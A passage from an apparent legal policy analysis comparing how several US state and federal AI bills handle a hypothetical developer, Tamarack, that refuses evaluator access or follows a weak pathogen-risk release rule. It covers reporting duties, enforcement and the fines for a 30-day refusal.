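The auditor's argument is harder to make in Illinois. SB 315 provides "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the secrecy terms that follow mention copying, retaining and removing materials, which suggests that "materials" means documents and files. The auditor's best reply is that the Illinois General Assembly, in the rules on transparency reports, required large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", so it evidently expected someone to verify them. But it could have meant the public, and requiring a readable summary doesn't give anyone a right to test the model. Tamarack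 would probably win unless it had made a specific public claim about the version without safeguards that the auditor could check only by testing that version.

H.R. 9925 adds "systems" to the list of things an evaluator may see but doesn't define the word. Tamarack could quote two other passages that bear on its meaning. One refers to a developer's "model, system, or operations", which suggests that a model and a system are different things. The other, in the section on state law, expressly mentions access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code", which shows that the drafters could name the model when they wanted to.

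The second passage also supports the evaluator's case. It stops states from requiring developers to open their models to auditors, and it would be odd for Congress to take that power from the states while giving federal evaluators no such access. A model's answers are also information, and the list in the access clause ends with "all other information reasonably necessary".

The IVO can also cite the plan that the Under Secretary approved when licensing it. If that plan includes tests with safeguards removed, Tamarack can hardly claim that the tests are unnecessary, and the IVO could lose its licence for skipping them. That alone is a good reason for an applicant to include such tests in its plan. The compliance auditor has no approved plan and only has to determine whether Tamarack followed its framework, so its request for such tests would probably fail unless the framework promised them.

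Tamarack's offer of its own test records has some value. If the company had run tests with the safeguards removed, evaluators could obtain those records under every bill except SB 813. Only SB 1047 comes close to requiring the company to run such tests.

### What if the framework permits the flaw?

Suppose Tamarack's framework contains the twenty-question rule, which blocks a release only if the model answers every pathogen question correctly. The model answers nineteen correctly and Tamarack releases it. The evaluator concludes that the rule is dangerously weak.

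Under SB 813, an independent verification organization (IVO) does not have to tell anyone what it finds at a developer it audits, and nobody can order the developer to make changes. The IVO's annual report to the state can leave those findings out.

The result in Illinois is close to the same. The auditor may criticise the rule but doesn't have to, because Tamarack followed it. The audit covers Section 10, which requires Tamarack to describe its risk thresholds but doesn't set any, so no official could use that section to demand a stricter limit.

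Illinois has two indirect routes, both open to interpretation. The first is the ban on false statements. If Tamarack had told customers that its model couldn't give expert help with pathogens, it could claim good faith until it saw the auditor's result, but repeating the claim afterwards would probably break the law. The second depends on whether Tamarack's own staff use the model. A large developer has to send the emergency management agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Act doesn't limit this to the developer's own assessments, so an auditor's written finding about internal use might count.

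S.2938 plainly requires the Energy Department to give Tamarack a formal report. The department's analysis for Congress need not name the model. The department clearly can't order a change, because the containment protocols and mitigation strategies in the bill are *recommended*.

Under SB 1047, by contrast, following a bad framework would not be a defence. The framework must specify protections that, if implemented, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. An auditor who thought the twenty-question rule fell short of that standard would have to report it as noncompliance. Whether it does fall short is an open question, and an auditor might look at what other developers do. If Tamarack's competitors block a release at ten correct answers, its rule would be hard to defend.

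Tamarack itself would also have to tell the state about the problem. Every year, and within 30 days of first releasing a model, a developer must send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or a more senior officer. In it, the developer must assess the risk that following the framework "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm, which is almost exactly Tamarack's situation. An officer who had read the auditor's report could not honestly omit the problem from the next annual statement, though the bill doesn't require an update before then.

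The auditor's staff might not have to wait for that. SB 1047 forbids a developer to stop employees from warning the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk, even if the company has broken no law. It defines employees to include contractors involved in assessing the risk of critical harm. An auditor's staff may qualify, depending on the state Labor Code's definition of a contractor, which the bill uses.

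No California official could directly order Tamarack to change its rule, but the Attorney General could sue, and a court that found a violation could issue an injunction. If the release amounted to an imminent threat to public safety, the company could also owe up to $40 million, 10 percent of the computing cost.

Under H.R. 9925, whether the flaw must be reported depends largely on who finds it. Like the Illinois auditor, the compliance auditor has no duty to mention a rule that Tamarack followed. The IVO must report any deficiency that keeps the company from an acceptable level of risk mitigation. It is unclear whether this flaw qualifies, because the bill's standard weighs the model's benefits against its risks, but an IVO that stayed silent would risk its licence.

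How soon the Under Secretary hears about it depends on what the IVO reported before. Suppose the IVO gave Tamarack a favourable assessment in January and concludes on March 1 that its earlier finding no longer holds. The deadlines would be:

- March 8: the IVO sends a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and to Tamarack.
- March 15: Tamarack tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
- March 22: the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
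- March 29: Tamarack sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary.

If this were the IVO's first assessment, the seven-day deadline wouldn't apply because there would be no earlier finding to correct. An IVO that found the flaw in its second week could wait nearly six months to include it in the regular report, unless it judged the risk imminent and had to alert the Commerce Secretary. The drafters could close this gap by requiring a supplemental report on any serious new deficiency, whether or not the IVO had reported before.

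Tamarack might try to redact the finding in the published version of a regular report. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who receives the reports, could then ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether it was too broad.

The Commerce Secretary could clearly order a change if the risk were imminent. An emergency order can tie restrictions on a model to particular safeguards, so the Secretary could keep it off the market until Tamarack fixed its pathogen filters. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions, so Tamarack couldn't avoid it by releasing a slightly modified copy. If the danger were serious but not imminent, it is unclear whether anyone could order a change. The Under Secretary could rewrite the minimum requirements for every developer's framework, but a new regulation normally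 requires public notice and comment, and Tamarack could sell the model in the meantime.

### What would 30 days of refusal cost?

Tamarack turns its evaluator away on June 1 and lets the evaluator in on July 1. Nobody is hurt, the model stays on sale throughout, and the company has never broken the law before.

| | Minimum fine | Maximum fine | Counted | Plain or open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None | None, or $40 million if the refusal is an imminent threat | Per violation | Plain unless the state alleges a threat |
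| SB 315 | None | $1 million | Per violation | Open whether a delay is a violation |
| SB 813 | None | None | Not applicable | Plain |
| S.2938 | $30 million | No limit | Per day | Plain, though the minimum may be $60 million |
| H.R. 9925, one evaluator refused | None | $30 million | Per violation, for each day | Plain, if all 30 days count |
| H.R. 9925, both refused | None | $60 million | Per violation, for each day | Plain, if all 30 days count |

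The $40 million penalty under SB 1047 is 10 percent of Tamarack's $400 million computing cost, assuming that cost matches market prices. The Attorney General would struggle to win that penalty for the refusal alone, and would probably sue over the release instead if there was evidence that the model was dangerous. Without such evidence, the state could seek an injunction and recover its legal fees, but Tamarack might pay no penalty for refusing an auditor who could have found the flaw.

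The Illinois maximum is $1 million, the Act's limit for a first violation. The technology vendor Carahsoft gives the same figure. Tamarack takes in that much revenue in about two hours and ten minutes.

Tamarack may not owe even that, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and, unlike H.R. 9925, doesn't require access to be *timely*. An auditor whom Tamarack shut out for June could still finish by December. Illinois could reply that the Act's access clause imposes a separate duty. If the state also persuaded a court to treat each day without access as a new violation, the maximum would be $88 million: $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29. That argument is weak, because the legislature expressly set a daily fine for missing disclosure statements but not for denying access.

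The two federal bills produce the same number in opposite roles:

30 days × $1 million = $30 million

Under H.R. 9925, this amount is the most Tamarack could owe for shutting out one evaluator, and a judge could fine it far less. S.2938 makes the same amount the minimum, so a judge could not go lower even for an honest mistake. A judge who thought the company had hidden something could set the fine as high as the Constitution allows.

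Both calculations are open to argument. H.R. 9925 requires timely access, so a court might excuse the first few days. If it excused five, the maximum for one evaluator would fall to $25 million. A prosecutor might instead count the refused records, interviews and systems as three separate violations and ask for $90 million. The bill doesn't settle this. It does bar a state from starting a case over a violation for which the federal Attorney General is already suing. If the federal government stayed out, two states could apparently sue over the same 30 days, but the limit applies per violation, so the second should have little left to collect.

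Under S.2938, a developer that withholds materials breaks one duty, and if it keeps selling the model, it also breaks the ban on deployment. A court could treat these as two violations a day, which would double the minimum penalty to $60 million. The phrase "per day of the violation" supports counting them as either one violation or two.

A fine also requires someone to notice the refusal. The Energy Department would know at once because Tamarack had refused the department's request. H.R. 9925 expressly lets an IVO refer violations to the Attorney General but has no such provision for the compliance auditor. Neither SB 1047 nor the Illinois Act requires an auditor to report being refused access. In Illinois, the delay might become known only months later, in the published audit report.

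The ban on deployment could cost Tamarack much more than the fine under S.2938. If all of its revenue came from this model, obeying the ban would cost it about $11 million a day, or $330 million over 30 days, while the minimum fine for ignoring the ban would be $30 million or $60 million. Ignoring it would still be risky because the bill sets no maximum fine, and Tamarack could not know how large the fine would be before deciding.
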